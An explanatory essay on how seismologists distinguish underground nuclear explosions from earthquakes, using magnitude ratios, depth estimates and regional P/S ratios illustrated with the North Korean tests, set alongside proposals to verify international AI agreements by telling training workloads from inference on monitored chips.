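# Telling explosions from earthquakes, and telling AI training from other computing

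## Two sorting problems: seismic events and computing workloads

Seismic discrimination is the practice of identifying what shook the ground, such as an earthquake, a mining blast, a rockburst in a deep tunnel or a nuclear explosion. Seismologists have worked on it in earnest since the late 1950s, because a ban on underground nuclear tests is hard to enforce without it. Workload classification is a younger field that uses readings such as power draw or network traffic, rather than the code, to identify what kind of job a computer is running. People who study international limits on artificial intelligence care about it because the chips that train a new AI model can also run finished models, simulate the climate or mine cryptocurrency. An agreement that caps training and permits everything else works only if someone can tell training from other jobs.

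### Detecting, locating and identifying

Monitoring a test ban involves three tasks that people often confuse. Detection means noticing a signal above the background noise at a recording station. Location means using the signal's arrival times at several stations to work out where and when the event happened. Identification means deciding what the source was. A network can detect and locate events very well but still identify them poorly.

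That gap has had political consequences. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, while Washington was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests. *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009) describes identification as the main technical difficulty from the first expert talks in 1958 to the final negotiation in 1996.

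Some arithmetic gives a sense of the size of the problem. The usual measure is body-wave magnitude (mb), which seismologists compute from waves with a period of about one second that travel through the Earth's interior. In 1988 the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress, reproduced a fit to ten years of global data in its chapter *Identifying Seismic Events*:

log₁₀ N = 7.47 − 0.9 mb

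Here N is the number of earthquakes a year at or above a given magnitude. The formula gives about 7,500 earthquakes a year at mb 4.0 and above, and about 21,000 at mb 3.5 and above. Lowering the magnitude by one unit multiplies the count by eight. Bowers and Selby put the main seismic network's detection threshold below mb 3.5 for nearly all continental land, and the identification threshold for methods that use distant recordings about half a unit higher. So if detection starts at 3.5 and identification at 4.0, about 13,500 earthquakes a year are large enough to detect but too small to identify by those methods.

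Analysts can set aside many earthquakes because of where they occur. Underwater sound sensors are very good at recognising nuclear explosions in the sea, so earthquakes beneath the ocean are not much of a worry. For the Soviet Union, *Identifying Seismic Events* started with the 7,500 earthquakes a year at mb 4.0 and above, kept the roughly 7 percent in the Soviet region, and then dropped the two-thirds of those that were offshore. That left 183 a year for analysts to identify.

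Computing has the same three tasks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training as separate violations. Most of the work on unauthorised data centres is detection and location, which means noticing a large electrical load or tracing where chips went after they left the factory. Knowing exactly where ten thousand chips are does not reveal what they are doing.

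### How earthquakes and explosions shake the ground

An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock, pressed together along a fault, slide past each other. Stress builds up over years, and then the blocks slip within seconds over an area that may be many kilometres across. An underground explosion instead pushes outward on the walls of a small cavity, with roughly equal pressure on every side.

Earthquakes and explosions both send out several kinds of seismic wave. In a P wave (P for primary, since it arrives first), the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel, so the rock alternately compresses and stretches. In an S wave, which is slower, the ground moves at right angles to the direction of travel. P and S waves are body waves, meaning they travel through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface, arrive later still, and have much longer periods,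 typically around 20 seconds.

In the simplest theory, an explosion produces only P waves, equally strong in all directions, and the first movement everywhere is a push away from the source. Slip on a fault produces mostly S waves. According to *Identifying Seismic Events*, an earthquake's P waves reach only about 20 percent of the level of its S waves and radiate in four lobes, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Earthquakes also produce more energy at long wavelengths because their sources are larger. These contrasts are the basis for discriminants, which are measured quantities whose values differ between two kinds of source.

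Early researchers expected explosions to produce hardly any horizontal shearing motion, but in the early 1960s they found that some produced a lot of it. After that, seismologists gave little weight to a discriminant until it had passed tests on recordings of actual explosions and earthquakes. Seismic waves cannot distinguish a single chemical explosion from a nuclear one, because both push on the rock in much the same way. Bowers and Selby state that telling them apart requires radioactive particles or gases.

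A seismic signal depends a good deal on how far the waves have traveled. Distant, or teleseismic, recording covers roughly 3,000 to 10,000 km. Waves that travel so far go deep into the Earth and come back up, and the P signal tends to arrive fairly clean. Regional recording covers distances up to roughly 2,000 km, where the waves stay mostly in the crust and the uppermost mantle. They arrive stronger, so stations can pick up smaller events, but the crust varies from place to place and distorts them. Early American work used regional recordings in the western United States, with discouraging results. Research turned to distant recording after an experimental array in Wyoming picked up clear P signals from presumed tests in Kazakhstan and Algeria. It returned to regional recording from the late 1970s onward, apparently because governments wanted to identify explosions below mb 4.

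### The treaty, its network and its data centre

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, military or civil, in the air, in space, under water and underground. Its verification system includes the International Monitoring System, a procedure for asking a state to explain a suspicious event, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures. The International Monitoring System will have 321 stations when complete. Of these, 170 are seismic stations, 50 of which send data continuously and 120 on request. Another 11 record sound in the oceans, 60 record very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere, and 80 sample the air for radioactive material. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of Nuclear Monitoring* reports that 307 stations already collect data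 and together send about 36 gigabytes a day.

The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there searches the records for signals, groups signals from several stations into events, and estimates each event's position, depth, time and magnitude. Analysts then correct the automatic list and issue a reviewed bulletin. The centre also screens events of mb 3.5 and above, a process Bowers and Selby still described as experimental in 2009. Screening sets aside events that are consistent with natural causes or non-nuclear human activity, and leaves the rest for closer study. The remaining events are unexplained, but screening does not show that they are explosions.

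Thirty years on, the treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states and lacks nine of them. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed. The ninth is Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the CTBT is"). In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th of the 188 signatories to ratify (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. The monitoring network and data centre already operate, but on-site inspections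 can't begin until the treaty enters into force, so for now verification depends almost entirely on what analysts can conclude from a distance.

### What an AI chip does in training and in inference

An AI model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the process that sets them, and it repeats one cycle over and over. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and compute a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs were. In the backward pass they go back through the same layers and compute the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Different groups of chips have usually worked on different examples, so they now exchange results and average them. With N groups the shared gradient is

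g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

The cycle ends with the optimizer update, which changes the weights. In its simplest form, the update replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where η is a small step size. Then the next batch begins.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes training runs in which hundreds or thousands of chips work together for weeks or months and compute thousands or millions of updates. Large models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights and must stay synchronized with the others. This is why O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call fast links between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced systems.

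Inference means using a finished model, whose weights stay fixed. In the first of its two phases, prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In the second, decode, they produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They must fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed limits how fast they can produce the answer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that chip utilisation and power draw are higher in prefill than in decode, and that a few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips are enough to run a model efficiently. Separate groups of chips serving different users have no gradients to share.

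Training and inference do differ, but they also overlap a lot. Prefill is similar to a forward pass, and both jobs consist of multiplying and adding. Some training methods increase the overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate answers by ordinary inference before the chips can compute an update from them.

### Who wants to tell them apart, and why

Suppose two states agree to limit training runs above some amount of computation and leave inference unrestricted. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal of this kind and points out that it needs a way to distinguish training from inference on monitored hardware. Counting chips shows only the most training an operator could have done. An operator with a large inference business will always have enough chips to exceed the threshold, even if it is complying with the agreement.

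Shavit's main idea was for chips to save occasional copies of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later check them against the developer's training records. But people also use these chips for work like climate modelling, and he saw no straightforward way to determine whether a given chip was training a neural network or doing something exempt. Until someone found one, some chips would have to stay outside the scheme, and inspectors could vouch only for those their owner had opted in, which would be a serious gap in a treaty between rivals.

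In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' workloads, using data that they already largely collect for billing and maintenance. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little outside traffic. A company would collect labelled examples of known workloads, use them to set thresholds or train a classifier, and compare the result for a customer's workload with what the customer had declared. They thought this was probably feasible for large-scale training and inference, but harder if the customer tries to disguise the work.

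Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case, in which the operator is a state with plenty of money and a reason to cheat. They think it is likely difficult to classify such a state's chip activity from outside readings such as power. They are more hopeful about capping the bandwidth between small groups of chips, which would make large-scale training impractical, or letting an inspector see the code briefly and record what the permitted work looks like. *Governing Through the Cloud* deals with cloud customers under contract rather than hostile governments, so the two works disagree less than they seem to.

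*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that mostly avoids the need to recognise training. An operator declares its work, a verifier checks that the declarations are accurate, and sensors such as power meters help establish whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. Some doubt that even a perfectly measured split between training and inference would be enough. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only such aggregate figures will not suffice.

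Test-ban monitoring serves as a precedent in this literature. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews it alongside nuclear safeguards and the American-Russian arms limitation treaties, and finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type. That record is encouraging but limited, because it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violation and would omit any that went undetected. Daley draws a different lesson from the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test-ban treaty's verification system. This technical work came before political agreement, and he thinks AI would need something similar on a much shorter timescale. Shavit's nuclear model was the inspection of civil nuclear plants, where inspectors know the sites in advance.

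### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Any test that sorts cases into two groups can go wrong in two ways.

| | Really an explosion (or training) | Really something harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Test flags it** | Correct detection (A) | False alarm (B) |
| **Test does not flag it** | Miss (C) | Correct clearance (D) |

The detection rate is the share of true cases that the test flags, A / (A + C). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, B / (B + D). An analyst who lowers the threshold for flagging will catch more explosions but also flag more earthquakes.

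The chance that a flagged case is real depends on how rare real cases are, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. An imaginary seismic test that detected every explosion but had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag 75 out of 7,500 earthquakes a year, or 2,250 in thirty years. The world has seen fewer than twelve nuclear tests in the past three decades, so nearly all of the alarms would be false.

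A single accuracy figure can mislead when the thing being detected is rare. If one job in a thousand is prohibited training, a test that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice, because of the consequences when a company wrongly reports a customer to a regulator. In computing, the meaning of an error rate also depends on what counts as one case. An earthquake is a single event that is over in minutes, while a training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces far more false alarms if every chip is tested every minute than if each run is tested once.

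## Body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes, and depth

In the 1960s seismologists noticed that underground explosions make much smaller surface waves than most earthquakes with P waves of the same size. The resulting test, called mb:Ms, compares an event's body-wave magnitude (mb) with its surface-wave magnitude (Ms), which seismologists measure from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Deep earthquakes also make weak surface waves, so analysts need an estimate of the event's depth as well.

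### How to calculate mb and Ms

To find mb, an analyst measures the largest swing in the P wave and calculates

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q(Δ, h)

A is how far the ground moved, in micrometres, and T is the period of that motion in seconds, usually about 1. Δ is the distance from the event to the station, in degrees around the Earth (one degree is about 111 km), and h is the depth of the event. Q is a correction from a published table for the weakening of the waves as they travel, so that near and far stations should get the same magnitude.

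The standard formula for Ms is

Ms = log₁₀(A/T) + 1.66 log₁₀ Δ + 3.3

Here A and T are measured from the Rayleigh wave, a surface wave that moves the ground in upright ellipses. T is close to 20 seconds. The second term corrects for distance, and the constant keeps the scale consistent with older ones. The treaty's data centre uses a different distance correction, as Koch notes in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event* (2010). On both scales, one extra unit means ten times the ground movement at the same period and distance.

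Each station produces its own estimate, and the event's magnitude is an average of these. Estimates of Ms can vary widely between stations because the rock along the path and under the station affects the waves, as Selby, Bowers and colleagues (2003) discuss in *Empirical path and station corrections for surface-wave magnitude, Ms*. A plain average is also too high for small events, because the stations that record them tend to be those where the waves happened to arrive strong. Bowers and Selby recommend statistical methods that account for the stations that detected nothing. They also say that analysts should calculate both magnitudes as if the source were at the surface, since an explosion would be close to it.

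### Why explosions make weak surface waves

Size and duration explain part of the difference. An earthquake of magnitude 5 breaks a patch of fault a few kilometres across, and the break takes a second or so to spread. An explosion starts in a cavity tens of metres across and does most of its pushing on the surrounding rock in a small fraction of a second. Earthquakes therefore put more of their energy into the long waves that Ms measures, so an earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb.

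An explosion mostly compresses the rock while an earthquake mostly shears it, and this difference also affects the surface waves they produce. Rayleigh waves combine compression with vertical shear near the surface. Love waves, the other main kind of surface wave, consist entirely of horizontal shear, so in the simplest theory an explosion produces none.

An explosion in hard rock pushes outward and also breaks the rock around it. *Isolating Source Information in mb and Ms with Model-Based Corrections* (Anderson, Patton and colleagues, 2010) models these effects as two sources in the same place, a sphere pushing outward and a vertical stretching that represents the broken rock. In this model, mb depends only on the outward push, while Ms depends on how the Rayleigh waves from both sources interfere. Where those waves partly cancel, an explosion that breaks less rock will have a larger Ms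 for its mb and look more like an earthquake.

An explosion can also release stress that was already in the surrounding rock, which seismologists call tectonic release. India's nuclear test of 11 May 1998 produced Rayleigh waves that were upside down compared with what simple theory predicts, at every station that observed them. Pakistan's test later that month produced Love waves larger than its Rayleigh waves at stations in Saudi Arabia and Thailand. At the Soviet test site at Shagan River, four of 71 presumed explosions had Rayleigh waves reversed in all directions. Bowers and Selby point out that if tectonic release can make larger Rayleigh waves than the explosion itself, it is not clear why mb:Ms should work at all.

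The mb:Ms criterion mostly works, at least for larger events. The explosions with odd surface waves that seismologists have studied still separate from earthquakes on it. But this is an empirical finding, and *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (Selby, 2015) still described the physical basis as not fully understood. A criterion based on past observations is weakest where there are few of them, such as at a new test site or for very small explosions. North Korea's first two nuclear tests were both small and at a new site.

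### An earthquake and an explosion with equal mb

Suppose an earthquake and an explosion happen at the same place and both have mb 5.0. A station 60 degrees (about 6,700 km) away records their Rayleigh waves at a period of 20 seconds. The earthquake moves the ground by 800 nanometres and the explosion by 50. These readings are invented, but the resulting magnitudes are realistic.

| | Earthquake | Explosion |
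|---|---|---|
| mb | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A, in micrometres | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| A/T | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| log₁₀(A/T) | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| 1.66 log₁₀ 60 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Constant | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| **Ms** | **4.85** | **3.65** |

The two events have P waves of the same size, but the earthquake's surface waves are 16 times larger, so its Ms is 1.2 units higher. India's May 1998 test, with mb 5.0 and Ms 3.3, had an even lower Ms than the invented explosion.

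### The old screening line and the North Korean tests

The data centre needs a rule for where earthquakes end and possible explosions begin. For years it used a straight line on a graph of the two magnitudes:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

At mb 5.0 the line is at Ms 4.05, so the earthquake described earlier falls above the line and the explosion falls below it. The centre screens out an event as an earthquake if it lies above the line by more than its margin of error. All other events stay on the list, including those above the line but within that margin.

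Drawing the line was hard because the centre had few explosions of its own to calibrate with. Its designers took magnitudes for past explosions from the US National Earthquake Information Center and converted them using the average difference between the two centres' magnitudes for earthquakes, which was 0.4 units in mb and 0.1 in Ms. Later studies found almost no difference in mb between the centres for explosions, so the mb conversion was wrong. The error happened to be on the cautious side, because lowering the explosions' mb made them look more like earthquakes and pushed the line up.

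Even so, the line was too low for the tests that North Korea announced on 9 October 2006 and 25 May 2009. Bowers and Selby give the 2006 test mb 3.94 and Ms 2.83. At that mb the line is at Ms 2.73, so the best estimate put a nuclear explosion slightly on the earthquake side. A small change in mb can reverse the result. The data centre's own bulletin gave the 2006 test mb 4.1, according to *The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site* (2007). With that value and the same Ms, the test would have fallen just below the line, on the explosion side.

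The 2009 test was larger, so it should have been easier to identify. The centre's bulletin gave it mb 4.5 from 45 stations and Ms 3.6 from 15. At mb 4.5 the line is at Ms 3.43, so this test also fell on the earthquake side. The centre kept it on the list only because it was within the margin of error.

Koch rechecked the recordings to see whether the Ms was wrong. Six of the 15 stations had given values 0.2 to 0.5 units above the average, and seven had given values about as far below it. The six high stations were all west and northwest of the test. One of the low readings, from station ATTU, was not based on a clear surface wave. Koch also found usable surface waves at seven more stations in the monitoring network, nearly all of which gave values above 3.6. With these included, the average rose to 3.74, and German regional stations averaged about 0.1 higher.

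So better data made the explosion look more like an earthquake. Koch's paper says that the centre might well have screened the test out if it had used the extra stations, and his conference abstract of the same year, *Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes*, says that it most likely would have. Screening out a nuclear test is the worst possible screening error, because a test that the centre has labelled natural may get no further attention, whereas an earthquake left on the list only takes up some of an analyst's time.

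### The revised line

The two tests prompted the centre to reconsider its rule. Selby, Marshall and Bowers (2012), in *mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, assembled magnitudes for 409 past underground nuclear explosions. Sianipar, Diansari and colleagues (2015), in *Discrimination of DPRK February 12th, 2013 Earthquake as Nuclear Test*, give the line they proposed:

Ms = mb − 0.64

The important change is the slope, from 1.25 to 1. Suppose that both magnitudes rise with the logarithm of the explosion's energy, W:

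mb = a + c log₁₀ W

Ms = b + d log₁₀ W

Eliminating W gives a straight line with slope d/c. Using a slope of 1.25 therefore assumes that Ms grows faster than mb as explosions get larger. Bowers and Selby had already pointed out that a standard explosion model predicts equal growth for both, so a slope of 1. If that is right, a line with a slope of 1.25 drops too fast towards small magnitudes and ends up below small explosions.

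| Event and source of magnitudes | mb | Ms | Old line at this mb | Revised line at this mb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 test, Bowers and Selby | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 3.30 |
| 2009 test, data centre bulletin | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| 2009 test, Koch's extra stations | 4.5 | 3.74 | 3.43 | 3.86 |

Both tests are below the revised line, even with Koch's higher Ms, although data from his German stations alone would put the 2009 test almost exactly on it. The two lines cross at about mb 6.2. At mb 4.0 the revised line is 0.56 units higher, so an earthquake needs surface waves about 3.6 times as large before the centre can screen it out. The revised line makes the centre less likely to screen out an explosion by mistake, but it also leaves more earthquakes unexplained, mostly small ones.

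Moving the line left open how large the margin of error should be. In *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms|mb Seismic Event Screening*, Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011) treat screening as a statistical test that assumes the event is an explosion unless Ms is implausibly high for one. They argue that the usual margin of error was far too small, because it shrank towards zero as more stations recorded the event. Averaging across stations removes errors that differ from station to station, but not errors that all stations share, such as those caused by a wrong depth or unusual rock around the source.

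Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, put numbers on this:

Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

The 1.4 is included because Ms is typically 1.4 units below mb for explosions. The 0.15 is the variance of the shared error, the 0.1 is the variance of each station's own error, and n is the number of stations. A high Z means the event would be unusual for an explosion. The magnitudes used here for the 2009 test are slightly different, mb 4.62 and Ms 3.687 from 27 stations, and give Z = 0.467 / 0.392, or about 1.2. About 12 percent of explosions would score at least that high, so the method does not reject the test as an explosion. Without the 0.15, Z rises to 7.7 and the method rejects a real nuclear explosion with near certainty, even though it uses the better slope.

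The same numbers give a rough estimate of how often the revised line would miss an explosion. With 27 stations, an event exactly on the line has a Z of about 1.9, and between 2 and 3 percent of explosions would have a higher Z. The margin of error that the centre adds to the line would make a miss even less likely.

### Why the method weakens for small events

Surface waves from small explosions are tiny. For the 2006 test, which had an Ms of 2.83, the standard formula gives a ground movement of about 8 nanometres at a period of 20 seconds for a station 60 degrees away. A movement that small is easily lost in the ground's constant background motion. Bowers and Selby expect Rayleigh waves from explosions of about mb 4.5 to go undetected except at stations within regional distance. In *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant* (1993), Woods, Kedar and Helmberger had already identified the difficulty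 of detecting distant surface waves as the method's main limit.

This affects explosions more than earthquakes, since their surface waves are weaker to begin with. A small earthquake may still have an Ms above the line, but a small explosion may have no Ms at all, in which case mb:Ms can't be used to classify it. The data centre recorded 12,120 events in 2008 and applied its screening criteria to only 1,772 of them, by Anderson and Selby's count. Presumably many of the others had no usable Ms.

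Surface waves from other events can also hide the ones an analyst needs to measure, and those from a large earthquake can go on for hours. When Pakistan tested again on 30 May 1998, an earthquake in Afghanistan about half an hour earlier hid the test's surface waves. *Identifying Seismic Events* cites studies of regional recordings which found that other events masked 10 to 20 percent of the surface waves from small events.

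A surface wave matched to the wrong event may be worse than none, because it can give an explosion a falsely high Ms. For India's May 1998 test, the American bulletin listed Rayleigh waves that came from a different disturbance, which misled several researchers. The data centre matches surface waves to events automatically. Condon, Keeble and Selby (2022) found in *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin* that the software can attach waves from more than 100 degrees away to a closer event.

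Stations closer to the source help with the noise, but the strongest surface waves they record often have periods well under 20 seconds, so the standard formula doesn't fit. Newer formulas allow other periods. Stroujkova and Bonner built one into a program for regional and distant recordings and report that it screened Eurasian earthquakes better than other well-known formulas.

Small earthquakes and small explosions may really have similar ratios of Ms to mb, in which case cleaner recordings won't be enough to tell them apart. Part of the usual contrast arises because earthquakes are large and slow, which small earthquakes are not. Some observations and models show the two groups converging below about mb 4.5, but researchers working on data from the Nevada test site found them diverging. Bowers and Selby did not settle the question, and the Korean tests suggest to me that a rule calibrated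 at one site may fail at another.

 

Some earthquakes also have weak surface waves for reasons unrelated to size. An earthquake's surface waves are strong in some directions and weak in others. If four out of five stations lie in weak directions, the average Ms can make an earthquake look like an explosion, so Anderson and colleagues' 2010 paper suggests using the highest station value instead. Shallow earthquakes on faults that slope at about 45 degrees, with one side thrust up over the other, are particularly hard to tell from explosions. Their P waves push upward at every distant station, as an explosion's do, and their Rayleigh waves can nearly vanish at certain periods.

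### Depth

Many earthquakes occur deeper than anyone can bury a bomb. As of 1988, according to *Identifying Seismic Events*, the deepest nuclear explosion had been about 2.5 km down, and very few holes of any kind went deeper than 10 km. Earthquakes can occur as deep as 700 km. If analysts can show that an event was well below any possible drill hole, they can rule out an explosion whatever its magnitude, without using surface waves.

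The most precise way to measure depth uses an echo. Some of the P wave leaves the source upward, bounces off the Earth's surface and then follows the direct P wave to the distant station. Seismologists call this echo pP. It arrives later than the direct wave by approximately

delay = 2h cos i / v

where h is the depth, v is the speed of P waves in the rock above the source, and i is the angle between the wave's path and the vertical. For a source at 10 km, with v at 6 km per second and i at about 22 degrees, the delay is 2 × 10 × 0.93 / 6, or 3.1 seconds. Another echo, sP, goes up as a slower S wave and turns into a P wave at the surface. With an S-wave speed of 3.5 km per second, it arrives about 4.3 seconds after the direct wave. Two echoes with the right spacing are good evidence that the analyst has identified them correctly.

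At 1 km the pP delay is only about 0.3 seconds. The P wave has a period of about one second, so the echo arrives during its first swing and the two merge. Echoes from deeper sources can also be hard to find, because P waves are often followed by other wiggles that look similar. Bowers and Selby report that routinely identifying these echoes has proved harder than seismologists expected. An analyst who finds candidate echoes at three or more distant stations can check whether the echoes' strengths relative to the direct P wave fit an earthquake at that depth.

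Without echoes, analysts have to estimate depth from the arrival times of the direct waves. Waves bound for distant stations leave the source steeply downward, so moving the source 10 km deeper shortens all their paths by a similar amount, and they arrive about 1.5 seconds earlier at every station. An event at the original depth that happened 1.5 seconds earlier would produce almost the same arrival times. A station very close to the event can distinguish the two, but there often isn't one. Even with regional stations, depths estimated from arrival times are typically unreliable for events shallower than 50 km.

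In 2009, the data centre's experimental rule screened out an event if its depth was greater than 10 km with 97.5 percent confidence. The centre also added an allowance, for example 20 km, for errors in its model of the Earth, so the estimated depth had to be well over 10 km. The rule removed about 15 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin.

Depth and mb:Ms partly compensate for each other's weaknesses, since a depth test removes the deep earthquakes that mb:Ms leaves on the list. Anderson and Selby studied formal ways to combine them. Each test gives the probability, p, that an explosion would look at least as unlike a typical explosion as the event does. Ronald Fisher's method pools the two probabilities. If each test gives p = 0.06, neither alone is enough to reject an explosion at the 5 percent level, but the pooled probability is about 0.024, which is low enough. Leonard Tippett's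 method uses only the smaller probability and rejects an explosion if it is below about 0.025, so the same event would stay on the list. Anderson and Selby tried both methods on the centre's 2008 data, with a simulated depth test in place of a real one.

A shallow depth doesn't identify an explosion, because many earthquakes are shallow. A depth estimate of 12 km with an error of 10 km either way is also inconclusive, because the source could still be shallow enough to be an explosion. For the 2006 North Korean test, the evidence of a shallow source was fairly good. A station in China recorded Rg, a short-period surface wave that only shallow sources produce strongly, and had not recorded it from a deeper earthquake nearby. Several distant stations recorded simple P waves with no clear echoes. Bowers and Selby concluded from this that the source was either an explosion or a shallow earthquake.

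## P and S waves at regional distances

Small explosions often produce no surface waves that distant stations can measure, so mb:Ms can't be used to identify them. Seismologists instead compare P and S waves recorded at regional distances. The P/S ratio is the amplitude of the P waves divided by that of the S waves in a chosen frequency band. Slip on a fault produces strong S waves and an explosion should produce few, so explosions ought to have higher ratios.

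*Regional Seismic Amplitude Modeling and Tomography for Earthquake-Explosion Discrimination* (Walter, Pasyanos and colleagues, 2008) dates the method's success to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when digital seismometers became common. Many researchers then found that the ratio consistently separated explosions from earthquakes if they used frequencies above roughly 2 to 4 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second).

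### Pn, Pg, Sn and Lg

A regional recording contains several P and S arrivals, because the waves can take more than one route. Seismologists call each arrival a phase.

| Phase | Type | Route | Typical speed | Arrival at 600 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pn | P | Down to the top of the mantle, along it and back up | 8 km/s | 75 s |
| Pg | P | Within the crust | 5–6 km/s | 100–120 s |
| Sn | S | Down to the top of the mantle, along it and back up | 4.5 km/s | 133 s |
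| Lg | S | Within the crust, bouncing between its top and bottom | 3.0–3.6 km/s | 167–200 s |

The times are distance divided by speed, and ignore the few extra seconds that Pn and Sn need to cross the crust.

Analysts can use the ratio Pn/Sn, Pn/Lg or Pg/Lg, depending on which phases reach the station. Lg travels well through continents but poorly through oceanic crust. Waves from North Korea that cross the Sea of Japan, for example, carry some of their S energy as Sn and some as Lg. An analyst who measured only Lg on such a path could mistake an earthquake for an explosion.

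### How to measure and correct the ratio

*Exploring the Effects of Emplacement Conditions on Explosion P/S Ratios* (Pyle and Walter, 2021) describes how to measure Pg/Lg. An analyst marks the two phases by hand, and software removes the effect of the instrument and filters the recording into narrow frequency bands. In each band, the software calculates the root-mean-square amplitude (the square root of the average squared motion) in the Pg and Lg windows. Pg has to be at least 2 times as strong as the noise in the minute before the first arrival, and Lg at least 1.5 times. The limit is lower for Lg because explosions have weak S waves, and a stricter limit would throw out recordings of the explosions that the ratio is meant to identify.

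The raw ratio also depends on how far the waves travelled, what they travelled through and how large the event was. To remove these effects, seismologists predict what an earthquake of the same size in the same place would have produced. The predicted amplitude of each phase is

A = S × G × B × C

S is the strength of the source, G is the weakening as the waves spread out, B is the energy lost along the path, and C is the effect of the ground under the station. For the source, Walter and colleagues use a standard earthquake model:

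S = F M₀ / (1 + (f/f_c)²)

M₀ is the seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size based on the area of the fault that slipped and how far it slipped. F is a constant and f is the frequency. Above the corner frequency, f_c, the source produces less energy as frequency increases. The corner frequency is proportional to the cube root of σ/M₀, where σ describes how strongly earthquakes in the region radiate for their size. An earthquake with 1,000 times the moment therefore has a corner frequency 10 times lower. Without a correction for this effect, two events of the same type but different sizes could look like different types.

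Seismologists set all the constants using earthquakes alone. This is a big advantage because most regions have plenty of earthquakes and no known nuclear explosions. After the correction, earthquakes should scatter around zero on a logarithmic scale and explosions fall above it.

Suppose an earthquake and an explosion of the same size both occur 300 km from a station, in different directions, and their waves travel through similar rock. The invented amplitudes below are for the 6–8 Hz band, in nanometres per second.

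| | Pg | Lg | log₁₀(Pg/predicted) | log₁₀(Lg/predicted) | Corrected log P/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for an earthquake | 20 | 50 | | | |
| Measured, earthquake | 18 | 56 | −0.05 | 0.05 | **−0.10** |
| Measured, explosion | 40 | 25 | 0.30 | −0.30 | **0.60** |

The explosion's P waves are four times as strong, relative to its S waves, as the model predicts for an earthquake. Suppose that three more stations record values of 0.30, −0.25 and 0.05 for the earthquake, and 0.15, 0.70 and 0.35 for the explosion. The first of these stations, used alone, would lead an analyst to mistake the earthquake for the explosion. But the averages over all four stations, 0.00 for the earthquake and 0.45 for the explosion, clearly separate the two. If each station's error is random and typically about 0.3, the error of the average is about 0.15 with four stations and 0.075 with sixteen.

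If a path model is wrong in the same way at every station, averaging across stations won't remove the error. Walter and colleagues show recordings of two earthquakes in the Zagros mountains that were about the same size and distance away. One had the strong Pn and weak Sn of an explosion, apparently because of the rock its waves had crossed. A single correction for distance can't account for this difference, so they were building maps of how strongly each part of a region weakens the waves.

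### Why higher frequencies work better

Walter and colleagues compared an earthquake with a nearby explosion at each of four test sites, in Nevada, Kazakhstan, China and the Russian Arctic. The explosions had substantial S waves at low frequencies, but these weakened at higher frequencies. North Korea's 2006 test had fallen on the earthquake side of the old mb:Ms line, but all three P/S ratios distinguished it from earthquakes, more clearly at higher frequencies.

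One likely reason is that explosions are shallow, so more of their S energy travels through the weak uppermost layers of the crust, which absorb high frequencies quickly. Another is that low-frequency S waves from explosions depend on local details. For Nevada explosions, the type of rock around the bomb seemed to affect the ratio below about 4 Hz but not above 6 Hz.

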